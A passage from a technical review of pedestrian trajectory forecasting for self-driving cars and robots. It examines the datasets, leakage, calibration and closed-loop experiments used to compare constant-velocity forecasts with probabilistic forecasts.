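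The datasets from automated-driving companies give positions on the ground instead of pixels, along with maps. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019) contains 1,000 scenes chosen by hand from drives in Boston and Singapore, with about seven pedestrians in view at any moment. Its labels are half a second apart, during which a pedestrian walks 0.7 m, so they show only roughly when someone stepped off a kerb. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi et al., 2023) and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (Ettinger et al.) provide ten positions a second and hundreds of hours of driving. Pedestrians appear in 57% of Waymo's scenes, and a third of the scenes in its standard validation set require a pedestrian forecast.

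Two recent datasets cover situations that the older ones leave out. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs a moving robot's view of pedestrians with the view from overhead cameras. PINNS, introduced in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), contains close encounters between pedestrians and vehicles recorded by public surveillance cameras.

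| Dataset | Filmed from | Place | Size | Positions per second | Observed / forecast (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | Fixed cameras | Switzerland, Cyprus | 1,658 tracks | 2.5 | 3.2 / 4.8 |
| Stanford Drone | Drone | One US campus | 10,240 tracks | 25 | 3.2 / 4.8 |
| inD | Drone | Aachen | Over 11,500 road users, 10 hours | 25 | Varies by study |
| JAAD | Car | North America, Eastern Europe | 2,800 pedestrians | 30 | 0.5 / 1.5 |
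| PIE | Car | Toronto | 1,800 pedestrians | 30 | 0.5 / 1.5 |
| IDD-PeD | Car | India | 5,000 pedestrians | 25 or 30 | 0.5 / 1.5 |
| nuScenes | Car | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 hours | 2 | 2 / 6 |
| Argoverse 2 | Car | Six US cities | 763 hours | 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Waymo Open Motion | Car | Six US cities | 574 hours | 10 | 1 / 8 |
| EgoTraj-Bench | Robot and overhead cameras | Indoors | 3.5 hours | 30 | 3.2 / 4.8 |
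| PINNS | Surveillance cameras | US, Japan, Thailand | 457 pedestrians, 189 vehicles | 30 | 3.2 / 4.8 |

For studies that use the usual 3.2 and 4.8 seconds, researchers first thin the faster recordings to 2.5 positions per second.

The observation window also excludes pedestrians who have only just come into view. An ETH/UCY test case requires eight seconds of unbroken tracking. In Argoverse 2, the main road user in each scene is always visible for all 11 seconds. The girl in Santa Monica came into view about a second before the impact, so she could not have been a test case under either rule.

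### What the predictor has already seen

The standard protocol for ETH and UCY is leave-one-scene-out. Researchers train the predictor on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each scene has been the test scene once. The alternative is to split each scene, for example using the first 70% of a recording for training and the rest for testing. The predictor then learns about the test scene during training, including where the doors are and which way people usually turn. Calibration tests by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues showed that forecasts tend to be less reliable in an unfamiliar scene.

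Both protocols are valid, since a robotaxi that drives the same streets every day resembles the split within a scene, and a car on its first visit to a town resembles leave-one-scene-out. But published scores are comparable only if they use the same protocol. Leave-one-scene-out is also less strict than its name suggests, because ZARA1 and ZARA2 show the same street. Its average gives every scene equal weight, so in a first-person version of the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, the 181 trajectories of the ETH scene counted as much as the 24,334 of UNIV.

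A more serious problem is leakage, where the training set contains positions that the model must predict in the test. It arises because researchers get more examples from small datasets by cutting each track into overlapping windows. A track of 29 positions yields ten windows of 20, each starting one step after the last. Nayak and colleagues made 1,597 windows this way from about 420 tracks, and used 1,260 for training and 337 for testing.

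Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 positions. If a program randomly assigns 80% of windows to the training set and 20% to the test set, a test window from the middle of a track has a 96% chance of having at least one neighbour in the training set. That neighbour contains at least 11 of the 12 positions the predictor is supposed to forecast, so a large network can score well by memorising tracks. Assigning whole tracks to one set or the other before cutting them into windows prevents this.

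Examples within the training set can overlap without harm. Baniodeh and colleagues cut 30-second recordings into 16-second examples that start 1.5 seconds apart, which gives about nine examples per recording. They also took about ten recordings from each drive, so a test set for such data should come from separate drives. Liu and colleagues split EgoTraj-Bench by time, with the earliest 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. Wilson and colleagues cut Argoverse 2 into scenes that do not overlap and split them at random, so the same intersection can appear in both the training and test sets, though no second of driving does.

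Even without leakage, treating related test cases as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Safaei (2026), in *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone*, compared a network with a constant-velocity Gaussian on seven video clips. The network's negative log-likelihood was better by 0.17, 0.23 and 0.47 at 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The 95% intervals for these gains excluded zero at all three times when Safaei resampled the test data by person, but only at 4.8 seconds when resampling was by clip. People in the same clip share a place, a crowd and the phone's errors, so the test had closer to seven independent cases than hundreds. The same caution applies to the five scenes of ETH and UCY.

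### Clean tracks and tracker output

Most benchmarks give the predictor better tracks than a car would have. People corrected many of the tracks by hand, and software smoothed others. Ettinger and colleagues produced Waymo's tracks with an offline system, which has no time limit and can use sensor readings from before and after each moment, so that the test would measure forecasting and not tracking. They found much larger position errors in tracks from an ordinary detector and tracker.

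Smoothing of this kind can also leak a little information about the future into a forecast's input. Suppose a woman walking at 1.4 m/s starts to slow down by 2 m/s every second, just as the forecast begins. At that moment, a car's tracker still measures 1.4 m/s. A program that averages her speed from 0.4 seconds before that moment to 0.4 seconds after it records 1.2 m/s, which is a clue that she is stopping. Bock and colleagues also smoothed the inD tracks using all detections of each road user. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps predictors, but the effect would be largest for sudden stops and starts at a kerb.

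EgoTraj-Bench tests predictors on past tracks taken from a robot's video, in which 37% of positions are missing or unusable. Liu and colleagues produced these tracks by running a standard detector and tracker on the video and projecting each person's feet onto the floor. They then matched the tracks to clean ones from overhead cameras and scored the forecasts against the clean future positions.

Noise in the observed tracks can greatly increase forecast error. The flow-matching predictor MoFlow has a best-of-20 average error of about 0.20 m on ETH and UCY with clean tracks. Its error rose to 0.67 m when a simulator rendered the same scenes from eye level and a detector and tracker supplied the past positions. However, this threefold rise reflects poor tracking in the rendered scenes, where observed positions differed from the true ones by 1.2 to 5.7 m on Liu and colleagues' measure, compared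 with 0.66 m for the real robot. MoFlow's error on the real recordings was 0.21 m.

Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor to reconstruct the clean past trajectory while forecasting the future, which reduced the error to 0.60 m on the rendered scenes and 0.19 m on the real ones. Filling in only the missing positions helped some older predictors but not MoFlow, because tracking errors also shift the positions that remain.

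One of their cleaning rules treats any position that implies a speed of 2 m/s or more as a tracking error, and drops any test case with fewer than three valid positions. This is sensible indoors, but it would be a problem for cars because it removes running children.

Without an overhead camera, a system can score its forecasts against its own later measurements, as Safaei did with phone video. A car could do this on every trip at no cost. The score measures how well the forecasts predict where the tracker will next place a person, which may not be where the person is. If the phone's estimated height above the floor is wrong, the forecast and the later measurement shift in the same direction, and the error cancels out in the score. The score also omits people whom the tracker loses behind a van.

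### Another city

Wilson and colleagues warn that pedestrian behaviour learned in one city may not carry over to another, so they drew their data from six. To measure how a predictor performs in a new city, researchers have to leave a whole city out of training and test on it, rather than split the data from all six at random.

In recordings of crossroads in Wyoming and Tokyo, Peng and colleagues found that the smallest distance between a pedestrian and a vehicle was typically 3 to 8 m. It was much smaller on a street in Surat Thani, Thailand, where pedestrians and vehicles moved at similar speeds. A predictor trained on the Wyoming recordings could wrongly flag ordinary encounters on the Thai street as emergencies.

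In the Indian videos by Bokkasam and colleagues, pedestrians often pause or change direction after starting to cross, and drivers seldom yield, even at crosswalks. SGNet, which predicts several possible paths, had a squared error of 88 pixels² on PIE, 197 on JAAD and 310 on the Indian data. The best method for predicting whether someone would cross ranked a random crosser above a random non-crosser 86% of the time on PIE and 71% of the time on the Indian data. The Indian dataset has its own training set, so these worse results come from a harder test, and a model trained only on video from Toronto would probably do worse still. Part of the increase in pixel error comes from camera movement, since the camera in PIE was often still.

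Peng and colleagues tested Trajectron++ on PINNS and measured an average pedestrian error of 0.96 m, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 m in the five ETH/UCY scenes. They attribute the gap mainly to close encounters with vehicles. It probably also reflects the small training set, the 0.28 m average error in their method for turning camera pixels into ground positions, and the exclusion of stationary people, who are the easiest to forecast. That exclusion also removes anyone who stood at the kerb throughout, although one of the most important things for a car to predict is whether a pedestrian will stay at the kerb or step into the road.

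Calibration can also fail in a new setting. On its benchmarks, Safaei's network produced regions that were slightly too large, as its 90% regions contained 93% of people at 4.8 seconds. On the phone clips, they contained 76%. The place, camera and tracker all changed at once, so the test cannot show which caused the drop.

### Why near-collisions are missing

Cheng and colleagues estimate from crash data that human drivers fail less than once in 28,000 hours. At that rate, 574 hours of ordinary driving, the size of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, would contain at most 0.02 failures. The 447,000 hours that Baniodeh and colleagues used would contain at most 16, and few of those would involve a pedestrian. Near misses are more common, but drivers and pedestrians usually prevent them several seconds ahead, so the recording shows a car slowing and a person waiting.

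Finding even ordinary encounters takes a lot of footage. Peng and colleagues started with over 100 hours of surveillance video and kept only the dense interactions, which left pedestrian tracks totaling 100 minutes.

Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger collection of drives for scenes in which a pedestrian and a vehicle interacted, road users came close together or someone accelerated hard. This gives more useful examples but distorts how often each behaviour occurs. If 2% of people at a certain kind of kerb step out, and the search makes those cases ten times as likely to enter the dataset, 17% of the people at such kerbs in the dataset will step out. A predictor that learns this figure will look perfectly calibrated on a test set chosen the same way but will overstate the risk more than eightfold on the road. Weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of selection would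 correct this, but only if the dataset's makers publish those chances.

Simulation can supply the dangerous cases. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) offers 198,157 encounters from the driving simulator CARLA. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) takes test scenarios from the inD recordings of real traffic and also uses the recordings as input to a traffic simulation. Simulated encounters can test whether a planner copes with a child who runs into the road, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because the simulator's designers chose the frequency. A predictor may also do well on simulated pedestrians only because it has learned the rule that moves them.

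### One recorded future per situation

Each moment in a real dataset happens only once, however large the dataset, so a recording cannot show how likely its outcome was. If a forecast gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing and she waits, the true chance could have been 5%, 30% or 60%. A single case can be strong evidence against a forecast that gave the outcome almost no probability, but it cannot confirm that a forecast's probabilities were right. Researchers therefore have to pool cases, and they need about 170 to tell a true chance of 30% from one of 40%.

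The calibration tests described earlier pool cases by what the forecast stated. Amirian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *OpenTraj*, pool by the past instead. To estimate what could follow an observed track X, they take every recorded track in the dataset and weight it by how closely its past resembles X:

p(Y | X) ≈ Σ_l w_l · K(Y, Y_l), with w_l = K(X, X_l) / Σ_j K(X, X_j).

Here X_l and Y_l are the past and future of recorded track l, and K is a Gaussian function that decreases as two tracks get further apart. Its width h determines how similar two tracks must be to count as the same situation.

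Suppose the dataset contains three comparable people, whose past tracks differ from the woman's by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 m. The first waited and the other two crossed. With h = 0.5 m, the weights are 60%, 39% and 1%, so the estimated chance of crossing is 40%. With h = 0.2 m, the estimate falls to 7%. With so few neighbours, the estimate depends mostly on h. People with similar tracks can also be in different situations, for example if one is looking at the car and another at a phone.

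Amirian and colleagues use the estimate to measure how widely futures spread after similar pasts, which indicates how useful a dataset is for evaluating a predictor's distribution. Where nearly everyone walks straight on, a single path does almost as well as a distribution. *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020) measures complexity differently. Both studies rank the HOTEL scene as the least complex, the ZARA scenes as intermediate and a busy crossing point in the Stanford data as the most complex.

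The Forking Paths Dataset provides several futures for the same past. It rebuilds real scenes in the CARLA simulator, where human annotators continue each pedestrian's recorded track towards different goals. A predictor that never forecasts one of these continuations has missed a mode, which an ordinary recording can't reveal because it contains only one future. The dataset can test whether a forecast includes both crossing and waiting, but not whether it gives them the right probabilities, because the share of continuations that cross the road depends on the goals in the annotation task.

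## Experiments that compare the two kinds of forecast

### A straight line against neural networks

In 2019 the leading pedestrian predictors were neural networks; some predicted a single path and others generated sample paths. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues tested both kinds against the constant-velocity forecast on the five ETH and UCY scenes, using the usual leave-one-scene-out protocol. The table gives errors averaged over the scenes.

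| Forecast | What the score counts | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | One path | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED (recurrent network) | One path | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM (recurrent, includes neighbours) | One path | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression | One path | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Plain LSTM | One path | 0.99 | 2.08 |
| Constant velocity with random turns | Closest of 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
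| Social-GAN | Closest of 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie | Closest of 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

The constant-velocity forecast had the lowest error of any single path. To compare it with the generative networks, Schöller and colleagues drew 20 copies of the straight line and turned each by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25°. For someone walking at 1.4 m/s, this fan of lines spreads the endpoints by nearly 3 m to either side after 4.8 seconds. The straight line itself missed the true endpoint by 0.83 m on average, so the fan is several times too wide to represent the uncertainty accurately. The fan still had a lower best-of-20 error than both generative networks on average, although Social-GAN did better in three of the five scenes. Best-of-20 error therefore gave little evidence that the networks had learned a better distribution than the fan.

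The networks did worse than the straight line partly because they had learned the layout of their training scenes. In the Hotel scene, most people walk at right angles to the main direction in the other four. A simple feed-forward network had an average error of 1.59 m there. After training on randomly rotated tracks, its error in that scene fell to 0.30 m, and its average over all scenes fell to 0.42 m, close to the straight line's 0.39 m. Cutting its input from seven past displacements to one barely changed its error, and adding the true future positions of the twelve nearest neighbours did not help. On these recordings, a pedestrian's present velocity holds nearly all the information that a network could use to predict a single path.

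In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) scored Social-GAN and four newer networks on the closest of 20 predicted paths and on a single predicted path. AgentFormer did best on the closest of 20, with an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.23 m and a final displacement error (FDE) of 0.39 m, but came second to last on a single path. Trajectron++ had the best single path of the five networks, with an ADE of 0.56 m and an FDE of 1.16 m. A constant-velocity forecast was more accurate, at 0.52 m and 1.14 m, and took 0.15 ms to compute, against 131 ms for Trajectron++.

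This test is somewhat unfair to the networks. For some of them, the program drew the single path at random instead of taking the most likely one, and a random draw from even a perfect distribution is on average further from the true path than the distribution's centre. But Trajectron++ also lost, even though it supplied its most likely path.

The two studies also report different errors for the same formula on the same scenes, 0.39 m and 0.52 m. One likely reason is that Schöller and colleagues kept test cases with as few as two future positions, and shorter forecasts have smaller errors. The 0.13 m gap is larger than most differences between predictors in either study, so readers cannot rank predictors by comparing errors from different papers.

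In individual cases, Uhlemann and colleagues found that the networks tended to predict movement for people who were standing still. In one example, none predicted that a pedestrian was about to change from one state of motion to another. A constant-velocity forecast cannot predict such changes either, and they matter most at a kerb. Uhlemann and colleagues expect constant-velocity forecasts to do much worse in traffic, and *Snapshot* provides a benchmark for testing this, with more than a million pedestrian tracks from Argoverse 2. In the Waymo tests by Ettinger and colleagues, a network with a map had an average error of 0.66 m over 8 seconds, against 1.55 m for constant velocity. The network was allowed six forecasts and the constant-velocity method only one, so part of that gap comes from the scoring.

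### Three networks with and without dropout

The studies above reduced probabilistic networks to one path, whereas Nayak and colleagues added uncertainty to deterministic networks with the Monte Carlo dropout described earlier. They ran an LSTM, a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN) and a hybrid of the two (CNN-LSTM) once with dropout off, then 30 times with 20% of the weights dropped, and scored the mean of the 30 paths. The table gives ADE/FDE in metres at 4.8 seconds, with the deterministic result before the arrow and the dropout result after it. The last row comes from Schöller and colleagues.

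| Network | ETH | ZARA1 | ZARA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.54/0.94 → 0.55/0.94 | 0.51/0.96 → 0.51/0.96 | 0.53/0.96 → 0.54/0.96 |
| 1D CNN | 0.71/0.90 → 0.69/0.84 | 0.75/1.02 → 0.73/0.99 | 0.86/1.16 → 0.85/1.15 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.68/1.11 → 0.48/0.82 | 0.73/0.99 → 0.50/0.83 | 0.95/1.27 → 0.77/1.12 |
| Constant velocity | 0.27/0.51 (Hotel) | 0.34/0.76 | 0.31/0.69 |

Dropout cut the CNN-LSTM's average error on ETH by 29%, helped the 1D CNN a little and did not help the LSTM. Nayak and colleagues conclude that the mean path of a probabilistic model is closer to the pedestrian's actual path than a deterministic forecast is.

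That conclusion is about two single paths, because the mean of 30 paths is itself a single path. Averaging helps for a reason that has nothing to do with stating uncertainty. If run n gives position yₙ, the mean of the runs is ȳ and the pedestrian ends up at y, then

|ȳ − y|² = (1/N) Σ |yₙ − y|² − (1/N) Σ |yₙ − ȳ|².

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the runs minus their variance. If one run is 0.6 m too far left and another 0.4 m too far right, the mean is 0.1 m too far left. An engineer could pass that mean to a planner that doesn't use probabilities and still get the full reduction in error.

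The gain is also large partly because the baseline was weak. A network trained with dropout should give roughly the same forecast from one run with all its weights as from the average of many runs with dropout on. The LSTM did, but the CNN-LSTM did not, which suggests that the CNN-LSTM's single full run was a poor forecast. Compared with the best deterministic network in each scene, the best dropout network had an ADE 0.06 m lower on ETH, 0.01 m lower on ZARA1 and 0.01 m higher on ZARA2. Its FDE was 0.08 m lower on ETH, 0.13 m lower on ZARA1 and no better on ZARA2.

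The paper has no constant-velocity baseline, and the constant-velocity results in the last row of the table suggest that it needed one. The "ETH" data seem to be the Hotel scene, where the constant-velocity forecast has about half the average error of the best network. If they are the other ETH scene, where it scored 0.58/1.15 m, the dropout network is more accurate. On both ZARA scenes, the constant-velocity forecast's ADE is at least 0.16 m lower than the networks'. The protocols differ, and the short test cases favor the constant-velocity forecast. But the networks also had an advantage because they trained on part of the scene they were tested on, possibly with overlapping windows from the same pedestrians in both the training and test sets.

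Some of the figures do not agree. The main table lists 0.71 m for the deterministic 1D CNN on ETH, but the baseline in the experiment on dropout rates is 0.95 m. The reported improvement in the CNN-LSTM's final error is at least 35% at every horizon, but the main table implies 26% at 4.8 seconds. Separate training runs could explain both discrepancies. If so, the variation between runs is larger than most of the improvements in the table.

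### Did the stated uncertainty hold up?

In the experiment's one test of the distribution itself, Nayak and colleagues checked whether the true position at each forecast step lay within two standard deviations of the mean. They did this separately along x, the main direction of walking in this scene, and along y. For Gaussian errors, 95% of the true positions should fall within that range.

At 3.2 seconds, the LSTM's intervals contained about 90% of true positions along x. Beyond 4.8 seconds, the CNN-LSTM did best, with about 80%. If the errors are Gaussian, 90% coverage means the real spread is 1.2 times the stated one, and 80% means it is 1.6 times. A planner that relied on these intervals would find pedestrians outside them two to four times as often as it expected. Every network did worse along y, where coverage fell steadily as the horizon grew from 3.2 to 8 seconds. Overconfidence is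 worse in this direction because a pedestrian who steps off the pavement into the road moves across their previous direction of travel.

The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. In an example with the CNN-LSTM, raising the rate from 20% to 40% widened the uncertainty along x considerably, though the pedestrian was no less predictable. The networks' average error rose with the dropout rate up to 40% and then fell at 50%. Nayak and colleagues call the fall counter-intuitive, and it may be noise.

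Even so, a spread that covers 80% or 90% of positions is useful to a planner, and a single path has no spread. The energy score of the 30 paths would have measured this benefit and could have been compared with the deterministic network's ADE in metres.

### The same planner with and without uncertainty

In their follow-up, Nayak and Eskandarian tested the forecasts on the simulated robot described earlier, which used a control barrier function as it moved among pedestrians replayed from the ETH and UCY datasets. The planner received only the predicted means in one run and also the standard deviations in another. Three more rows of results show the probabilistic planner with different forecast horizons.

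| Setting | Path (m) | Time (s) | Smallest gap to a person (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic forecast | 16.3 | 17.2 | −0.14 | Collision |
| Probabilistic forecast | 17.1 | 20.0 | 0.92 | Reached goal |
| Probabilistic, 1.6 s ahead | 22.0 | 30.4 | 2.10 | Ran out of time |
| Probabilistic, 3.2 s ahead | 16.9 | 17.2 | 1.90 | Reached goal |
| Probabilistic, 4.8 s ahead | 22.7 | 14.4 | 2.92 | Reached goal |

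The negative gap means that the robot and a pedestrian overlapped by 14 cm. With the uncertainty included, the robot kept almost a metre away, but its path was 5% longer and its trip 16% slower. The robot with the shortest horizon never came within 2 m of anyone and failed only by exceeding the 30-second limit. The robot with the longest horizon took the longest path but arrived soonest.

The collision happened because the only margin in the planner's required clearance is one standard deviation of the forecast. With a deterministic forecast that margin is zero, so the robot could plan a path that passed people with no gap, and any small forecast error could cause contact. Engineers usually add a fixed margin when a forecast has no uncertainty, but Nayak and Eskandarian did not test that version. Their experiment therefore shows that some margin is better than none, but not that the margin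 should come from a predicted distribution.

The rows in the table above may also each come from a single run. They have no stated spread, whereas the results for types of constraint are averages of five runs. If each planner collided in half of all runs, one run of each would give the result in the table one time in four. The noise can be estimated from the barrier function with a probabilistic forecast, which appears in the paper's comparisons of constraints, forecasts and horizons, apparently with the same 4.8-second horizon each time. Its smallest gap was 1.03, 0.92 and 2.92 m respectively, and its travel time was 10.8, 20 and 14.4 seconds. The 2 m range in smallest gap for what seems to be one planner is nearly twice the difference between the two kinds of forecast.

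A second test used people whom a depth camera had tracked in a corridor 3 m wide, a setting absent from the training data. It compared only the constraints, with no run using the deterministic forecast. Such a run would have been informative, because stated uncertainty should help most with unfamiliar people.

Experiments with physical robots have found smaller effects. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested Social-GAN and a constant-velocity forecast in the same model predictive controller on a self-balancing robot, with people walking around it in a laboratory. Social-GAN's accuracy on recordings carried over to the laboratory, but the robot was no safer or more efficient with it than with the constant-velocity forecast. Similarly, in SCOPE's simulated corridor test, a Kalman filter and a single diffusion path succeeded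 almost equally often.

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) found differences between predictors when people shared a confined space with a robot. With no forecast, the robot moved efficiently but did not anticipate where people were going. With the least accurate learned forecast, it became overcautious. People moved more smoothly around robots whose forecasts had lower ADE, though they did not report less discomfort. One participant described the robot that used constant-velocity forecasts as "aware".

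### Does accuracy on recordings carry over to driving?

Robots in corridors move at walking pace, so forecasts for cars need separate tests. The largest comparison of simple and complex forecasts for driving is *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, which ran eight predictors in a traffic simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. It tested each predictor with two planners, running 50 scenarios per experiment with each. The simpler planner, RVO, uses one predicted motion per road user to avoid collisions over a short time. DESPOT searches through many possible futures and adds random noise to the motion it simulates. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness. Near misses of less than 1 m counted against safety because DESPOT rarely hit anything.

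ADE measured on recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance. With DESPOT, driving even tended to be better with less accurate predictors. The published figures imply that using Dynamic ADE, the error measured inside the interactive simulation, changed the correlation from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always goes with better driving.

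The study attributes 77% of the mismatch with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, to this difference between recorded and simulated traffic. These percentages are not shares of a whole, because replacing ADE with the best-of-six error also closed 70% of the mismatch with RVO by itself, and that figure and the 77% add up to more than 100%. Crediting a predictor for its alternative paths therefore made recorded error a better guide to driving. The effect was much smaller with DESPOT, perhaps because that planner already considers many futures.

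The study then varied how much computing time DESPOT had. At 30 Hz the simulation ran in real time. At 3 Hz and 1 Hz it ran 10 and 30 times slower, which gave slow predictors longer to finish. Higher scores are better.

| Predictor | Output | Time per forecast | Score at 30 Hz | At 3 Hz | At 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | One path | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | One path | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
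| LSTM | One path | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social-LSTM | One path | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | Several paths | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | Several paths | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | Several paths | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the DESPOT planner drove best with the constant-velocity forecast. Computing speed explains most of this lead, because DESPOT can search further when each forecast takes a millisecond. But even with 30 times as long to plan, it drove about as well with single-path predictors as with those that output several paths. This is the clearest case on simulated roads of deterministic forecasts doing as well as multi-path ones.

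The simulated experiment with the DESPOT planner is weaker evidence against probabilistic forecasting than it appears. DESPOT adds its own noise, so its search includes some uncertainty around the path even when the predictor supplies only one. The simulated road users also follow a motion model, which may make them easier to predict than a person deciding whether to cross.

### One path or several, on recorded roads

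In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) examine the planner's ability to use a distribution. They took 50 scenes of 15 seconds from the nuPlan driving data, chosen because the car's path crossed or merged with someone else's, including at pedestrian crossings. They ran each predictor in every scene with two planners: one that uses only the most probable path of each road user, and a branching planner of the kind described earlier. A constant-velocity forecast has only one path, so for the branching planner they made six variants that turn, speed up or brake. An "oracle" replayed what the other road users did in the recording.

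The table gives the collision rate and nuPlan's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Collisions, one path | Collisions, branching | Score, one path | Score, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 10% | 4% | 0.693 | 0.836 |
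| AutoBot | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 14% | 4% | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Constant velocity, or six variants | 18% | 4% | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the one-path planner, constant velocity tied for the best score among the real predictors, even though it had the most collisions. With the branching planner, the constant-velocity variants scored worse than every learned predictor. Excluding runs with the oracle, the one-path planner collided in 49 of 350 runs and the branching planner in 18.

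Most of the improvement must come from features of the branching planner other than its use of a probabilistic forecast. With the oracle, which supplies only the correct future and so leaves no alternative modes to plan for, that planner still reduced collisions from 12% to 2%. It builds its driving corridors from a reachability analysis, and it drove more slowly with every predictor. The effect of the modes is visible only in the comparison between predictors, where a single collision shifts a rate by two percentage points.

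The constant-velocity forecast did well with the one-path planner partly because it was stable. When two modes have similar probabilities, their order can change between time steps, and a planner that follows only the more probable one alternates between braking and continuing. AutoBot's predictions jumped about five times as much between time steps as the constant-velocity forecast's, and the one-path planner scored worst with AutoBot and its smaller version. The branching planner was much less sensitive to these jumps because it prepares for both modes.

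Accuracy on recordings was again a poor predictor of driving performance. Wayformer had the lowest error on recordings, but MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters than MTR, drove best. Driving with the branching planner stayed robust until the average error in the simulation reached about 1.3 m. The other road users replayed their recorded motion, which made the runs comparable but removed the interaction with the car that mattered so much in the simulated-traffic study.

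### Waymo's scaling experiment

Baniodeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about scores on recordings. They took Waymo's family of forecasting models, which differ only in size and training, and gave each a short extra round of training so that it could drive along a given route. In each 30-second simulated scenario the model made a new plan ten times a second. It sampled 128 possible trajectories for the car and chose the one with the lowest value of

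(average distance to the other samples) − α · (extra progress along the route).

The rule picks a path near the middle of the distribution and pushes it forwards with strength α. The car executed the first 0.1 seconds of that path, then planned again. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a significantly longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

As training computation grew, the number of failures fell along a power law, as did the distance errors on recordings. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including the one by Bouzidi and colleagues, found no link between the two because their predictors differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* likewise interprets the result as a relationship that holds within one family of models but not between families.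 *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found, in a different simulator, that collisions and departures from the road also fell with more training data, but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes for a model trained to imitate drivers.

The Waymo result is of limited use for choosing between a single path and a distribution. Every model in the series outputs a distribution, so there is no deterministic model to compare. The failure count combines collisions with differences in pace, so a model can lower it by matching the human driver's speed more closely without hitting fewer people. Deterministic and probabilistic predictors are also, almost by definition, trained on different objectives, and Baniodeh and colleagues list this among the differences that break the link.

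*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy with diversity, meaning how well the predictions cover the directions in which a road user might go, and adapts the evaluation to the scenario. In closed-loop tests on real driving data, this evaluation followed driving performance more closely than ADE and FDE did. However, diversity does not measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

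### What a fair comparison needs

None of these experiments changes only the kind of forecast. The simplest way to isolate that change is to train one network once, on a proper score such as the energy score or negative log-likelihood, and give the planner either the whole distribution or its best single path. The SCOPE experiment came closest. One of its comparisons removed only the spread around three diffusion trajectories, and success fell at three of the four crowd sizes.

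The deterministic planner also needs a margin chosen as carefully as the probabilistic planner's risk limit δ. If the forecast error at a given horizon has the same standard deviation σ for every pedestrian, a fixed margin of σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) gives the same clearance as a Gaussian chance constraint, so the two planners are identical. A predicted distribution can help only if its spread differs between pedestrians or it has more than one mode.

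Suppose that four in five pedestrians are walking along a pavement, with a σ of 0.3 m, and one in five is near a kerb, with a σ of 0.9 m. For a 5% risk of crossing the edge of the required clearance, the first group needs a margin of 0.49 m and the second needs 1.48 m. A single margin of 0.71 m also gives a 5% risk on average, but it is too wide on the pavement, where the risk is 1%, and much too narrow near the kerb, where the risk is 22%. An experiment on ETH and UCY, where nearly everyone resembles the first group, would find little difference between the two planners.

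Planners must travel at the same pace for a fair comparison of safety, because any car can avoid pedestrians by waiting. The probabilistic robot in the test by Nayak and Eskandarian was slower than the deterministic one, and Bouzidi and colleagues' branching planner was slower than the single-path planner. To correct for such differences, Baniodeh and colleagues tuned α for each model until all were about equally assertive. Another way is to run each planner at several margins or risk limits and plot its collision rate against its travel time, where the better forecast gives the lower curve.

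Every table that compares the two kinds of forecast should include constant velocity in two versions, the plain line and the line with a spread fitted to past errors at each horizon. The second version is very easy to add. If a learned distribution does not beat it, the benefit comes from having some uncertainty and not from the network. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues raised a robot's success rate by about three percentage points with a calibrated training loss, but they compared learned predictors only with one another.

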